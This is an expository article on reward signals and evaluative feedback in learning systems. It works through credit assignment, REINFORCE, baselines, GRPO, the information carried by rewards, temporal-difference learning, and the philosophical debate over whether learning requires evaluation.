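# Reward signals and evaluative feedback in learning systems

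## Learning systems, feedback and the credit assignment problem

A learning system is anything that changes its later behaviour or predictions in response to experience. A rat that runs a maze faster on its tenth attempt than on its first is a learning system, and so is a spam filter that catches more junk mail after its owner has flagged a few hundred messages. An ordinary thermostat is not, because experience doesn't change how it responds to temperature.

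Experience could change a learning system in many ways, and something has to determine which changes occur. Often it is a signal of success or failure, such as a food pellet, a point in a game or a tick beside an answer. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on learning from such signals, report that research on animals inspired many of the field's core algorithms, and that these algorithms have since given neuroscientists an influential model of the brain's reward system. Researchers disagree about whether learning needs such signals at all, and their disagreement is hard to follow without a few technical terms.

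### Basic terms

Suppose a robot rolls along a corridor to a junction. The room on the left holds food, worth 10 points, and the room on the right holds water, worth 6. The robot makes the trip many times, and its designers want it to collect as many points as it can.

A parameter is an adjustable quantity inside a learning system, and the system learns by changing its parameters. The simplest version of this robot has one parameter, the probability that it turns left. A large neural network, a program built from many simple units with weighted connections between them, has billions of parameters, including the weight of each connection.

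A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions in each situation. "Turn left seven times in ten" is a policy for the junction. Sutton and Barto allow for anything from a lookup table to a long search, and they call the policy the core of the learner because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. In the one-parameter robot, changing the parameter is the same as changing the policy. The link is less direct in a neural network, where changing one weight can alter behaviour in thousands of situations at once.

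A reward is a number given after an action or outcome to score how good it was, such as the 10 for reaching the food. Its source is partly a matter of convention. In Sutton and Barto's account, the environment sends it to the learner. Murphy's book-length survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), does the same in some of its formal definitions, but also draws a learner that computes its own reward by comparing its present state with a goal. A sensor in the food room could transmit the 10 to the robot, or the robot could compute it from the weight of its tray.

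A value function is a stored estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. The junction itself gives no reward, but it has a value that depends on what the robot does there: 10 if it always turns left, 6 if it always turns right, and 8.8 if it turns left seven times in ten (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6). Because value takes in the long run, a place that gives little immediate reward can have a high value because of where it leads. Sutton and Barto regard reward as more basic than value, since without rewards there would be nothing to estimate. A value function also differs from a world model, which stores what follows what and need not contain any judgement of what is good.

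Many systems count distant reward for less than near reward. Murphy describes the usual device, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, food six steps from the junction would be worth 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3, while water one step away would be worth 5.4, and the robot would do slightly better by turning right. (In what follows the two rooms are equally close.)

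A loss is the number that a training procedure reduces, and the designer chooses its formula. Say the robot estimates how far it has rolled by counting wheel turns and multiplying by a parameter *w*, its current estimate of the metres covered per turn. With *w* at 0.4, ten turns give an estimate of 4 metres, but a tape measure gives 5. If the designer chose squared error, the loss is (4 − 5)² = 1.

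The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. Here the loss is (10*w* − 5)² and its slope is 20(10*w* − 5), which is −20 at *w* = 0.4. The slope is negative, so increasing *w* slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all modern neural networks, changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Subtracting 0.002 times the slope moves *w* to 0.44, which raises the estimate for ten turns to 4.4 metres and reduces the loss from 1 to 0.36.

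### The credit assignment problem

Learning at the junction is unusually easy because one action produces one reward immediately. Most results come only after a long chain of actions. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the example of chess, where the learner receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but only when the game ends. The learner can tell from a −1 alone that something went wrong, but not where in the game it happened.

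Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described the credit assignment problem in 1961. In chess, or in writing a computer program, success and failure are easy to recognize, but each result follows from "a vast number of internal decisions", and the learner has to divide the credit among them. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collect six later restatements of the problem and find that all of them converge on Minsky's question, but that researchers still lack a settled mathematical definition of credit.

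An obvious shortcut is to share the credit equally, so that if winning took a million decisions, each would get a millionth. Minsky thought this could work only in machines whose decisions were largely independent of one another, and that such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems. He pointed to a system built by Friedberg, an early researcher in machine learning, that wrote 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. It generated instructions at random, ran the result and, when the program worked, raised the chance that each of its instructions would appear in the same place again. The system solved some extremely simple problems, but took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Part of the trouble was that it changed one instruction at a time, so it searched in small steps. Minsky thought the way it assigned credit mattered more, because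 a working program succeeds through groups of instructions acting together, and a single instruction has little merit of its own to reward.

Demski (2019) states the problem more generally in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Someone or something has a task, pursues it with a strategy made of interacting pieces, receives feedback on how well the strategy is doing, and needs to adjust the strategy in response. Credit assignment is "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements". The pieces can be rules, people or the weights of a network. A company that loses money also has a credit assignment problem, though usually an easier one than the chess player's, because its managers can see whether sales fell or costs rose and have some idea which department to look at.

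### Which moment, and which component

After a bad result, it may be unclear when the mistake happened or which part of the system made it. Researchers call these the temporal and structural credit assignment problems. Tavakoli's 2021 doctoral thesis, *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, defines the temporal problem as dividing credit among the actions in a sequence, and the structural problem as dividing it among the internal decisions that could have been involved in producing an action.

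The robot can have either problem without the other. Suppose it turns left at second 12 and reaches the food at second 32, and on the way it straightens its wheels, slows for a doorway and blinks a light. The turn earned the 10 points, although the blink came closer to them in time. Now suppose the robot turned right and collected only 6 points, and everyone agrees the turn was the mistake. We still don't know whether the camera software misread the sign on the food room, the map was out of date, or the robot had the wrong figures for food and water.

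A value function helps identify which point in a sequence of actions deserves credit or blame for the outcome. Sutton and Barto show this with tic-tac-toe. One way to improve at the game is to play many rounds with a fixed policy and keep the policy if it wins often. That method credits everything in a winning policy, including its moves for positions that never came up. Their alternative keeps a table of the estimated chance of winning from each position, starting at 0.5 for all undecided positions. After most of its moves, the program shifts the earlier position's estimate slightly towards the later position's. If the program's chances worsen, the estimate drops from one position to the next, well before the game is over.

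Early proposals for deciding which component deserves credit ran into trouble. Demski describes John Holland's classifier systems from the 1970s, which consisted of many small rules. A rule that produced a good output received credit and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. This allowed some rules to accumulate credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. Backpropagation is a sounder method. It works backwards from the loss through the layers of a neural network and computes the gradient for every weight, so that one overall number yields a separate correction for each weight. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) treats it as the standard example of structural credit assignment, with the caveat that it needs help from other methods when cause and effect are many steps apart.

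Both problems persist, and longer tasks have made them worse. Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, all from January 2024 to July 2026. These models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A solution to a hard competition problem can run to 30,000 tokens or more, with a single reward at the end for a correct answer. A model that works as an agent, browsing the web or repairing software over dozens of turns, routinely uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Several widely used training methods give every token in a run the same credit, so if the run fails, a wrong command at the third turn receives the same penalty as the dozens of sound actions after it.

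That is very close to the equal sharing that Minsky dismissed, yet Zhang grants that it works on shorter answers. Demski's explanation is that if a learner credits every action that came before a reward, the useful actions still get more credit on average, because the undeserved credit varies from one attempt to the next and eventually cancels out. This variation adds noise, so the learner needs many more attempts. Minsky was right that equal sharing is inefficient, but modern computers can often run the extra attempts.

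However, more attempts do not always settle the matter. Zhang proves that a record of what a learner observed, did and received can leave open even whether an action helped or hurt. The proof also applies to the robot. Suppose a hidden switch, absent from the robot's records, points left half the time and right half the time. The robot always turns the way the switch points, and it always finds food. In one possible building, the left room always has food, and the right room has it only when the switch points right. In another, the arrangement is the mirror image. The robot's records look identical in the two buildings, however long they grow, but turning left is the better habit in the first and the worse one in the second. To tell the buildings apart, someone has to put the robot back at the junction with the switch in the same position and make it take the other turn.

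### Three open questions

Demski conjectures that predicting and acting differ in how a system can get its gradient. A system that predicts can compare its prediction with what happened and move towards what happened, as the robot did with the tape measure. A system that acts has no such comparison to make. When the robot turns right and receives 6, it does not learn that the left room would have given it 10, so it cannot yet tell whether to turn right more often or less.

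This example bears on whether learning requires feedback that marks something as good or bad. The robot's estimate of distance improved when it was given the tape measurement, without anyone scoring the estimate. But a designer had chosen to minimize squared error, and that choice arguably already contained a standard of good and bad.

Systems can also differ in what they keep from such marks. After a hundred trips, the robot might store two numbers, 10 for left and 6 for right, or a map with food in one room and water in the other. Both lead it to turn left today, and it is not obvious whether the difference matters beyond today's choice.

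Finally, reward signals may be missing or unreliable. The sensor in the food room might report on only one trip in ten, award 10 points for an empty room, or send random numbers. The robot's parameters may still change, but experiments are needed to find out what, if anything, it learns from such signals.

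## Three kinds of learning signal: evaluation, instruction and prediction error

Suppose the robot turns right at the junction and receives 6 points. Sutton and Barto call this evaluative feedback, because the points score the turn without showing whether a better one was available. If a supervisor instead told the robot, "You should have turned left," that would be instructive feedback, which gives the correct action. A learner has to use the two kinds of feedback differently.

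Sutton and Barto distinguish evaluative from instructive feedback by whether it depends on what the learner did. Purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action taken, so the robot would have received a different reward, 10, if it had turned left. Purely instructive feedback is independent of the action, so a supervisor would tell the robot that left is correct whichever way it turned. A learner with only evaluative feedback therefore has to explore, whereas a robot with a supervisor can learn the correct turn without making it.

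Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, points out that learning signals also differ in whether they give the direction of the correction. When the robot estimated 4 metres and the tape measure gave 5, the sign of the error showed that the estimate was too low. If the robot had learned only that it was off by one metre, it would have had to try a longer and a shorter estimate to see which was better. Barto therefore warns against describing all error correction as trial and error. When a neural network adjusts its weights after a wrong answer, the error already gives the direction of the change, so the network is not experimenting, even though it may look as if it is.

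Prediction error, the difference between what a system expected to observe and what it observed, doesn't fit neatly into either evaluation or instruction. Suppose the robot expects to see a door after 5 metres and sees it after 4. The robot needs no supervisor, because it only has to remember its prediction and wait. The error has a direction, and the door is at 4 metres whatever the robot guessed, so the signal is very close to instruction in form. But it concerns what the robot perceived, not what it should do. A robot could learn to predict the contents of both rooms perfectly and still have no indication of which to enter.

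The robot's guess doesn't affect where the door is, but the robot's movements affect whether it sees the door. A robot that never turns right cannot correct its predictions about the room on the right, so learning to predict can also require exploration.

### One correct action in four

A small calculation shows how much the choice of signal matters. The robot now faces four doors instead of the junction, and only one leads to food. It keeps a score for each door and converts the scores into probabilities of choosing each door with the softmax formula, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four. Raising one door's score makes the robot more likely to choose that door and less likely to choose the others. All the scores start at 0, so each door starts with a probability of 0.25.

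With instructive feedback, a teacher names the correct door after every trial. The standard rule raises that door's score by a step size, here 1, times the difference between 1 and the door's current probability. On the first trial, the correct door's score rises by 0.75 and the other three scores fall by 0.25 each, whichever door the robot chose.

With evaluative feedback, the robot receives 1 for the correct door and 0 for any other. The basic method for learning from such rewards is REINFORCE, which belongs to a family of methods that Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. It takes the change that would make the chosen action more likely and multiplies it by the reward that followed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form for a sequence of actions:

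∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ ]

Here θ is the parameters, J is the expected reward, and π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability of taking action aₜ in situation sₜ. Gₜ is the reward collected from that point on, and E is an average over the learner's own attempts. In the four-door example, each attempt has only one action. If the robot picks the correct door, that door's score rises by 1 × 0.75. If it picks a wrong door, Gₜ is 0 and no score changes. The robot picks correctly a quarter of the time, so the average rise is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

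On average, the reward thus moves the correct score a quarter as far as the label does. This ratio always equals *p*, the probability of trying the correct door, because the label changes the score by 1 − *p* and the reward changes it by an average of *p*(1 − *p*). With a hundred equally likely doors, the label would move the score by 0.99 and the reward would move it by an average of 0.0099. Language models choose each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. If a model started out choosing evenly among 100,000 tokens, REINFORCE would on average push it towards a single correct token 1/100,000 as strongly as a label would. This is a large part of why developers train language models on text before they train them on rewards.

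*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same ratio by starting from training by label and rewriting it as training by reward. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce worked answers, which serve as labels. The SFT update can be rewritten as a reward update, with a reward of 1 for matching the worked answer exactly, 0 for anything else, and an extra weight of 1/*p*. In the example, dividing 0.1875 by 0.25 gives back 0.75.

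Wu and colleagues regard the extra weight as a defect, because it makes the model change most in response to the parts of a worked answer that it found least likely, which can be accidents of wording. They therefore multiply each token's update by *p*. With four doors, this would raise the correct score by 0.1875 on every trial, a change that REINFORCE produces only on average. When they trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its average score on five tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.6% with the smaller updates. So the larger update from a label helps when the learner has no idea what to do, but may be a drawback when it already knows most of the answer.

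### Equal rewards, baselines and the advantage

Now suppose that all four doors lead to food and the robot always receives 1. Each trial raises the score of the door it tried by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25. Each door gains 0.75 on a quarter of the trials and loses 0.25 on the rest, so its average change is 0.1875 − 0.1875 = 0. The same holds for any constant reward *c* and any starting probabilities, because a door with probability *p* gains *c*(1 − *p*) when the robot tries it and loses *cp* when it doesn't, and the two cancel on average.

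An average of zero doesn't mean that nothing changes. Each trial still makes the chosen door more likely, and a run of such accidents can carry a policy a long way from where it started. (What happens when researchers actually train language models on constant rewards is a matter for experiment.)

Because of this cancellation, a designer can subtract a constant from every reward without changing what the robot learns on average. Sutton and Barto call the subtracted number a baseline and prove that any value works, even 1,000, as long as it doesn't depend on the action chosen. A well-chosen baseline also makes the updates vary much less. With one good door, the average reward is 0.25. If that is the baseline, picking the correct door raises its score by 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Picking a wrong door, from which the robot learns nothing under plain REINFORCE, now also raises the correct door's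 score, by 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The average update is still 0.1875, but the variance, a measure of how widely the updates scatter around their average, falls from 0.105 to 0.047.

Sutton and Barto tested a learner with and without a baseline on randomly generated problems with ten actions each, where the rewards centred on 4. Without the baseline, the learner was significantly worse at finding the best action. Nearly every reward was positive, so trying nearly any action, even a bad one, made the learner more likely to choose it again.

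Researchers call the reward minus a baseline of this kind the advantage. It measures how much better an action turned out than the learner could have expected. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) also uses the term for supervised fine-tuning, which it describes as a policy-gradient method in which every token of the teacher's answer has an advantage of exactly 1. The learner can still learn from this uniform score because the teacher, who knows the answer, chose the tokens, and that choice contains the information. When the learner picks its own actions, a uniform score averages out and teaches nothing, as in the result for constant rewards.

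### Comparing several attempts at one problem

To train a language model on rewards, developers need a sensible baseline for each problem, because success on a hard problem is better evidence of a good method than success on an easy one. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, a verifier marks each answer, and the average mark becomes the baseline. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes GRPO as a prominent method for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, and names DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among the systems that used it.

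As given in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), the formula subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. A further term limits how much changing any one token's probability can improve the training objective.

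Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. A single correct answer in eight has an advantage of about 2.65, while each of four correct answers has an advantage of 1. The scale of the original marks does not affect the advantages. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that designers typically give a wrong answer either 0 or −1. With either value, two correct answers in eight each have an advantage of +1.73.

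If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. A model with a one-in-four chance of success on a question will fail all eight attempts about one time in ten. When that happens, the developers have spent compute on eight answers from which the model learns nothing about that question.

### Information per trial

One can also compare a label and a reward by the information they contain, measured in bits. One bit is the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers, so naming one of four equally likely doors takes 2 bits.

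The reward provides less information on average. A success identifies the door, which provides 2 bits, but it happens only a quarter of the time. A failure rules out one of the four doors, which provides about 0.42 bits. The average is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits. This is an upper limit, since a reward may be unreliable and a learning rule may not use all the information in it.

The gap between the information in a label and in a reward grows with the number of options. With two doors, each provides exactly 1 bit, because finding the wrong door reveals the right one. With a thousand doors, the label provides almost 10 bits and the reward about 0.01.

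For language models the comparison looks even worse, because the reward often arrives only after thousands of tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of about 3 bits of information per token of ordinary training text. As a check, it estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage in its parameters for each token of its training data. A right-or-wrong mark contains at most 1 bit for a whole answer. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, concludes that when an answer runs to thousands of tokens, a model absorbs roughly a thousand times less information per token from rewards than from supervised learning.

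If that is right, a model should need very little room to store what it learns from rewards. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA adapter for that model had about 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's original parameters. This agrees with the prediction but isn't a strict test, because the adapter had far more room than the argument required.

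In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems while changing only 13 numbers (26 bytes, or 208 bits). Training with rewards raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%. In the reward runs, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, so whatever it learned from as many as 90,000 rewards fitted into 208 bits.

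Some of the 15-point gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form, since the same untrained model already scores 88% on this test in the paper's other experiments, which take their baselines from earlier work. Morris and colleagues also mention that models of this family may have seen similar problems before. But one easy test can't account for the gain across six mathematics tests, including much harder ones, where training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training the whole model raised it to 55.2%.

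*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that calls itself speculative, argues that rewards can work well despite carrying little information because that information concerns only success. Most of the information in a worked answer concerns its exact wording, which hardly affects whether the answer is right. Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Over many fresh attempts, the features that lead to success keep coinciding with high rewards and the incidental features average out, whereas a model copying one worked answer has no way to separate the two.

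The essay supports its argument with the observation that a model improves less when developers train it to imitate its own successful answers than when they train it with rewards, although imitation provides a signal for every token. Even so, according to the essay, a few bits can't teach a model very much. Rewards can adjust a model that already succeeds some of the time, but they couldn't teach it a language from nothing. This fits the four-door calculation, in which the average update shrinks as the probability of trying the right action falls.

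The ceiling is low because the learner gets a single mark at the end, not because the mark is a reward. Fifty right-or-wrong marks, one for each step of a solution, could contain up to 50 bits, but it is difficult to find someone or something to supply them.

### Turning late rewards into immediate ones

A learner can supply some of the missing feedback itself by learning to predict reward. Barto describes a system in which an actor chooses actions and an adaptive critic learns a value function, which it uses to score the actor's choices as they happen.

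The critic could learn by waiting to see how much reward eventually came, but it would then have to remember all its earlier predictions until the end, and in a task that never ends it would wait forever. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by comparing each estimate with the next one, as the tic-tac-toe program did with its positions. If the estimates are correct, the value of the previous situation should equal the reward just received plus the discounted value of the present situation. The temporal-difference error is the amount by which this fails:

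error = *r* + γ*P*(now) − *P*(before)

After each step, the critic moves its previous estimate part of the way towards *r* + γ*P*(now), where *r* is the reward, γ is the discount factor and *P* is the critic's estimate.

For example, the robot might pass positions A, B and C on its way to the food, which is worth 10. Every estimate starts at 0, there is no discounting, and each update corrects half of the error.

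| Estimates after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Trip 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Trip 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
| Many trips | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On the first trip, only the last step produces an error. On the second, moving from B to C also produces one, because C now has a value, and by the end of the third trip A has a value too. Suppose that on the fourth trip the robot leaves B for an empty cupboard, which the critic values at 0. The error is 0 + 0 − 5 = −5. The critic lets the robot receive this evaluation immediately, rather than after it finds out that it has missed the food.

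The critic corrects each guess with a later guess, which Barto compares to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". The later guess tends to be better because it includes a reward that has actually arrived. The estimates still converge on the correct values under fairly general conditions. Roughly, similar situations have to recur, and the critic has to be able to recognize them.

In the version that Barto describes, the same number trains both parts. For the critic it is a prediction error, though one about reward instead of doors or distances. For the actor it is an evaluation. A positive error strengthens the action just taken, a negative error weakens it, and an error of zero leaves it alone, but none of them shows which action would have been best. (Barto also saw a resemblance between this signal and the activity of the brain's dopamine cells.)

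Sutton and Barto trace the earliest published rule of this kind to Ian Witten, who submitted it to a journal in 1974. They developed the actor-critic design around 1981 and applied it to balancing a pole. The idea became central to learning in games, but it has been less useful for language models. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, developers have tried adding value functions to reward training and found that simpler, GRPO-style methods do better.

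### Cases that strain the definitions

An ordinary thermostat doesn't learn, although the gap between its target of 20 degrees and a reading of 18 looks like a learning signal and has a direction. Barto distinguishes matching from maximizing. A thermostat matches a target and stops when it reaches it, while a system that learns from rewards has no such target and keeps looking for something better.

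Suppose the thermostat has to learn when to start heating so that the room reaches 20 degrees by seven in the morning. On Monday it starts at half past six, and at seven the room is at 18 degrees. The reading depends on what the thermostat did, so by Sutton and Barto's test it is evaluative. But if the designer has built in the fact that starting earlier makes the room warmer, the thermostat can also infer from the reading that it should start earlier. Without that fact, it would have to try other starting times and compare the results. So the same measurement can be nearly an instruction for one learner and only an evaluation for another, depending on the information each already has about the effects of its actions.

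Written criticism is harder to place. "Your third step is wrong" depends on what the learner wrote, as an evaluation does, but it also narrows down what to change. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out how much this helps. They consider a solution with *L* steps and *S* candidates for each step, and calculate how the difficulty of learning grows with different kinds of feedback:

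- With a single mark for the whole solution, it grows as *S* to the power *L*, because the learner may have to try every combination.
- If the feedback also gives the position of the first mistake, it grows as *S* × *L*, because the learner can settle one step at a time.
- If the feedback corrects the first mistake, it grows only as *L*.
- If the feedback gives the whole solution, it doesn't grow at all.

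For five steps with ten candidates each, these come to 100,000, 50, 5 and 1, leaving out constant factors. Correction of a first mistake fits the definitions least well, because it supplies a correct answer but depends on the attempt, since a different attempt would have gone wrong somewhere else. Sutton and Barto allow for this by distinguishing sharply only between the pure forms of feedback. Xu and colleagues prove that, by their measure, feedback is never harder to learn from than rewards if it distinguishes between possible rewards at least as well as the rewards themselves would. But the learner has to be able to interpret the feedback, so a system that can't read would learn nothing from "Your third step is wrong".

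*Rewards as Labels* (2026) treats a verifier's 1 or 0 as a category label that sorts a model's answers into correct and incorrect, which makes training a classification problem. This may improve training, but the labels are still evaluations, not instructions about how to answer the question. The model gets labels only for answers it wrote, and each label shows only whether that attempt succeeded, so "incorrect" doesn't reveal the right answer.

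The last case is the loss used to train language models on text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is 2 bits, the same as the information in a label for one door out of four. The token in the text is the same whatever the model predicted, so the feedback passes the test for instruction. The loss is also a prediction error when the text is simply something to predict, but the same formula teaches the model what to do when the text is a worked answer for it to imitate.

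Gradient descent uses the identity of the correct token, not just the loss, to raise that token's probability and lower the others. A model given only a loss of 2, without the token, would have to change its predictions and see whether the loss fell. Philosophers can still reasonably ask whether the loss counts as an evaluation, since it is a single number that is lower for better predictions and so looks like a score.

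## The argument that learning requires evaluation

If a loss counts as a score, then even a robot that learns distances from a tape measure is learning from evaluation, and perhaps every learner is. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have defended versions of this view for more than a century. Most of their reasons fit into one argument with three premises:

1. Learning is change for the better, not mere change.
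2. Any experience is compatible with many changes, and most of them would not help.
3. Only a signal that ranks outcomes as better or worse can select the changes that help.

The conclusion is that learning requires evaluation. The argument's defenders lean on different premises, and they don't all mean the same thing by evaluation.

### The law of effect and its successors

The oldest of these versions comes from Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who studied how cats learn to escape from boxes. His law of effect, stated in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), holds that when satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur in it, and that discomfort weakens the connection. He defined a satisfying state by the animal's behavior, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. The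 satisfaction has to come soon. Thorndike wrote that a cat would quickly form the habit of turning a button if this opened the box after one second, but would almost certainly never learn to do so if the door took 500 seconds to open.

By the 1970s the law of effect had a poor record. Dennett (1978) complains in *Brainstorms* that behaviourists, psychologists who built their theories on the law, could defend it only by inventing rewards and past experiences for which they had no evidence. For example, someone facing a robber for the first time hands over their wallet, although no one has ever rewarded them for doing so. A behaviourist has to suppose that something in the person's past was similar in the relevant way. Dennett still argues, in one of the book's essays, "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", that any adequate psychology must include some form of the law.

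Dennett argues that psychology has to explain intelligence without assuming it at the start. Natural selection explains wings and eyes in this way, because variations arise blindly and the useful ones survive. The law of effect explains behaviour in the same way. Links between situations and responses arise more or less arbitrarily, and rewards preserve the ones that work. Dennett adds that an "inner environment" in the brain can test a plan and reject it before the animal acts on it, which is faster and safer than trying everything out.

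Dennett then argues by elimination that all genuine learning works by generating candidates and testing them. He calls the argument "as intuitive as it is sketchy". A system that learns ends up with a design it didn't have before, and the information in the new design must come from somewhere. If a programmer supplies all of it, the system has not redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system has only entered a phase that its maker built in, as an alarm clock does when it rings at seven. So the new design must depend partly on something the old one left open, such as an accident inside the system or an event outside it. Accidents will improve a design more often than chance only if the system can reject the bad ones, so it must contain a generator and a tester somewhere.

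Rohde and Di Paolo's *"Value Signals" and Adaptation* describes the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory that a value system in the brain evaluates behaviour. The system signals success or failure, and success strengthens the connections that took part in the behaviour. A value system for reaching, for example, becomes active when the hand comes close to its target. The circuits that move the arm have no standard of their own and change according to the signal. Evolution fixes the value system before birth.

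Richard Sutton, Barto's co-author, made a related case against language models in a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so there is nothing to learn from having acted. A learner with a reward has a definition of the right action, so it can take advice from people and later check whether the advice was good. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called having a goal "a central part of the mind".

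*Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) is the most recent and most ambitious version of the argument. Berg argues that every learner must compute whether an outcome brought it closer to its goals or took it further away. A loss of 0.3 shows that an output missed its target, but not which way the parameters should move. Berg claims that a learner needs a signal with a positive or negative sign to determine that direction, and he identifies the sign with a feeling.

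### Improvement without a signal

Defining learning as improvement helps exclude changes in behaviour that aren't learning. Thorndike lists fatigue, disease, growth and old age among the things that change how an animal responds to a situation, and most of these are not learning. If the robot bends an axle on a doorstep and veers left from then on, experience has changed its behaviour, but it hasn't learned to veer left.

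But people also learn phobias, superstitions and bad habits. Thorndike knew this, and named overeating and intoxication among the most powerful human satisfiers. His provisional hypothesis was that each neurone keeps the connections that favour its own life processes, whether or not they benefit the animal. A morphine habit would then form because the drug suits the neurones at the time. This keeps the premise that learning is change for the better intact, but if "better" means whatever the mechanism happens to preserve, almost any lasting change is for the better, and it becomes hard to exclude the bent axle from learning.

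Dennett's requirement is easier to defend. He asks only that learning improve a design more often than chance would, so many phobias can still count as learned. One could also count greater accuracy as an improvement, so that acquiring an unwelcome and useless fact would still count as learning.

Even if learning is always improvement of some kind, it doesn't follow that the learner needs a signal of what is better. A leather shoe gradually moulds itself to its owner's foot. This response to experience makes the shoe fit better, but no part of the shoe compares one fit with another. An observer needs a standard to call the change an improvement, but the change itself requires only that the leather be soft. Although nobody would call the shoe much of a learner, it illustrates that a definition of learning cannot settle what mechanism produces it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the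 other two premises.

### How much experience leaves open

In *Learning and pleasure*, a section of *The Emotion Machine*, Marvin Minsky illustrates how a learner could draw many lessons from one success. A child named Carol tries several ways of filling a pail and finally manages it with a spoon. She might conclude that spoons are good for filling pails. But she was also wearing certain shoes, the weather was cloudy or clear, and she may have frowned while using the spoon. From the success alone, she could also learn that frowning helps.

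So an experience alone is compatible with many changes, but a learning rule may narrow them to one. After the robot's tape measurement, gradient descent with a fixed step size allowed only one change. The rule computed the new value directly from the error, without generating and testing candidates.

Dennett could reply that the designer who chose the rule did the real selecting. But that would make the robot like the alarm clock, which seems wrong because the robot's final setting depends on the corridor it measured. He could instead say that the robot's old design selects among the events that happen to it, since the same rule would have responded differently to a different measurement. This is closer to what the essay says about input from outside, but it makes selection a very weak requirement, because any system that responds differently to different inputs would meet it, whether or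 not it rejects anything.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, finds a similar shift elsewhere in Dennett's work. Dennett sometimes counts an animal as testing its options internally if it uses any information from the environment to filter what it does. Godfrey-Smith objects that such a filter need not assess consequences, since even an animal that has merely learned to expect food after a bell has one. The comparison with natural selection holds only if something inside the animal assesses the likely consequences of an action, which is a much more demanding ability.

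Evaluation, like experience, leaves open what the learner should change. Carol's success felt pleasant, but she still had to work out whether to credit the spoon or the frown. A reward of 10 is also compatible with many changes to the learner. Ranking the outcome narrows down those changes only when some method of credit assignment, which is not itself a ranking of outcomes, connects the outcome to particular parts of the learner.

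### Learning from co-occurrence

The simplest apparent counterexample to the third premise is Hebb's rule, under which a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when both are active together. Godfrey-Smith describes how it could produce the kind of learning Pavlov found in dogs. Cells A and B both connect to cell C, but at first only A's connection is strong enough to make C fire. Suppose A responds to food, B responds to a bell, and C causes salivation. Suppose also, with numbers invented for illustration, that C fires when its input is at least 1, A supplies 1, and B supplies 0.2. Each time the bell rings with the food, B and C are active together and B's connection grows by 0.2. After four pairings B supplies 1, and from then on the bell alone makes the dog salivate.

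Nothing in this process registers that food is good. If A responded to an electric shock and C pulled the leg away, the arithmetic would be the same. Godfrey-Smith therefore imagines an animal that cannot tell good outcomes from bad ones. It could still learn that one event follows another, and could benefit by responding to the second event in advance.

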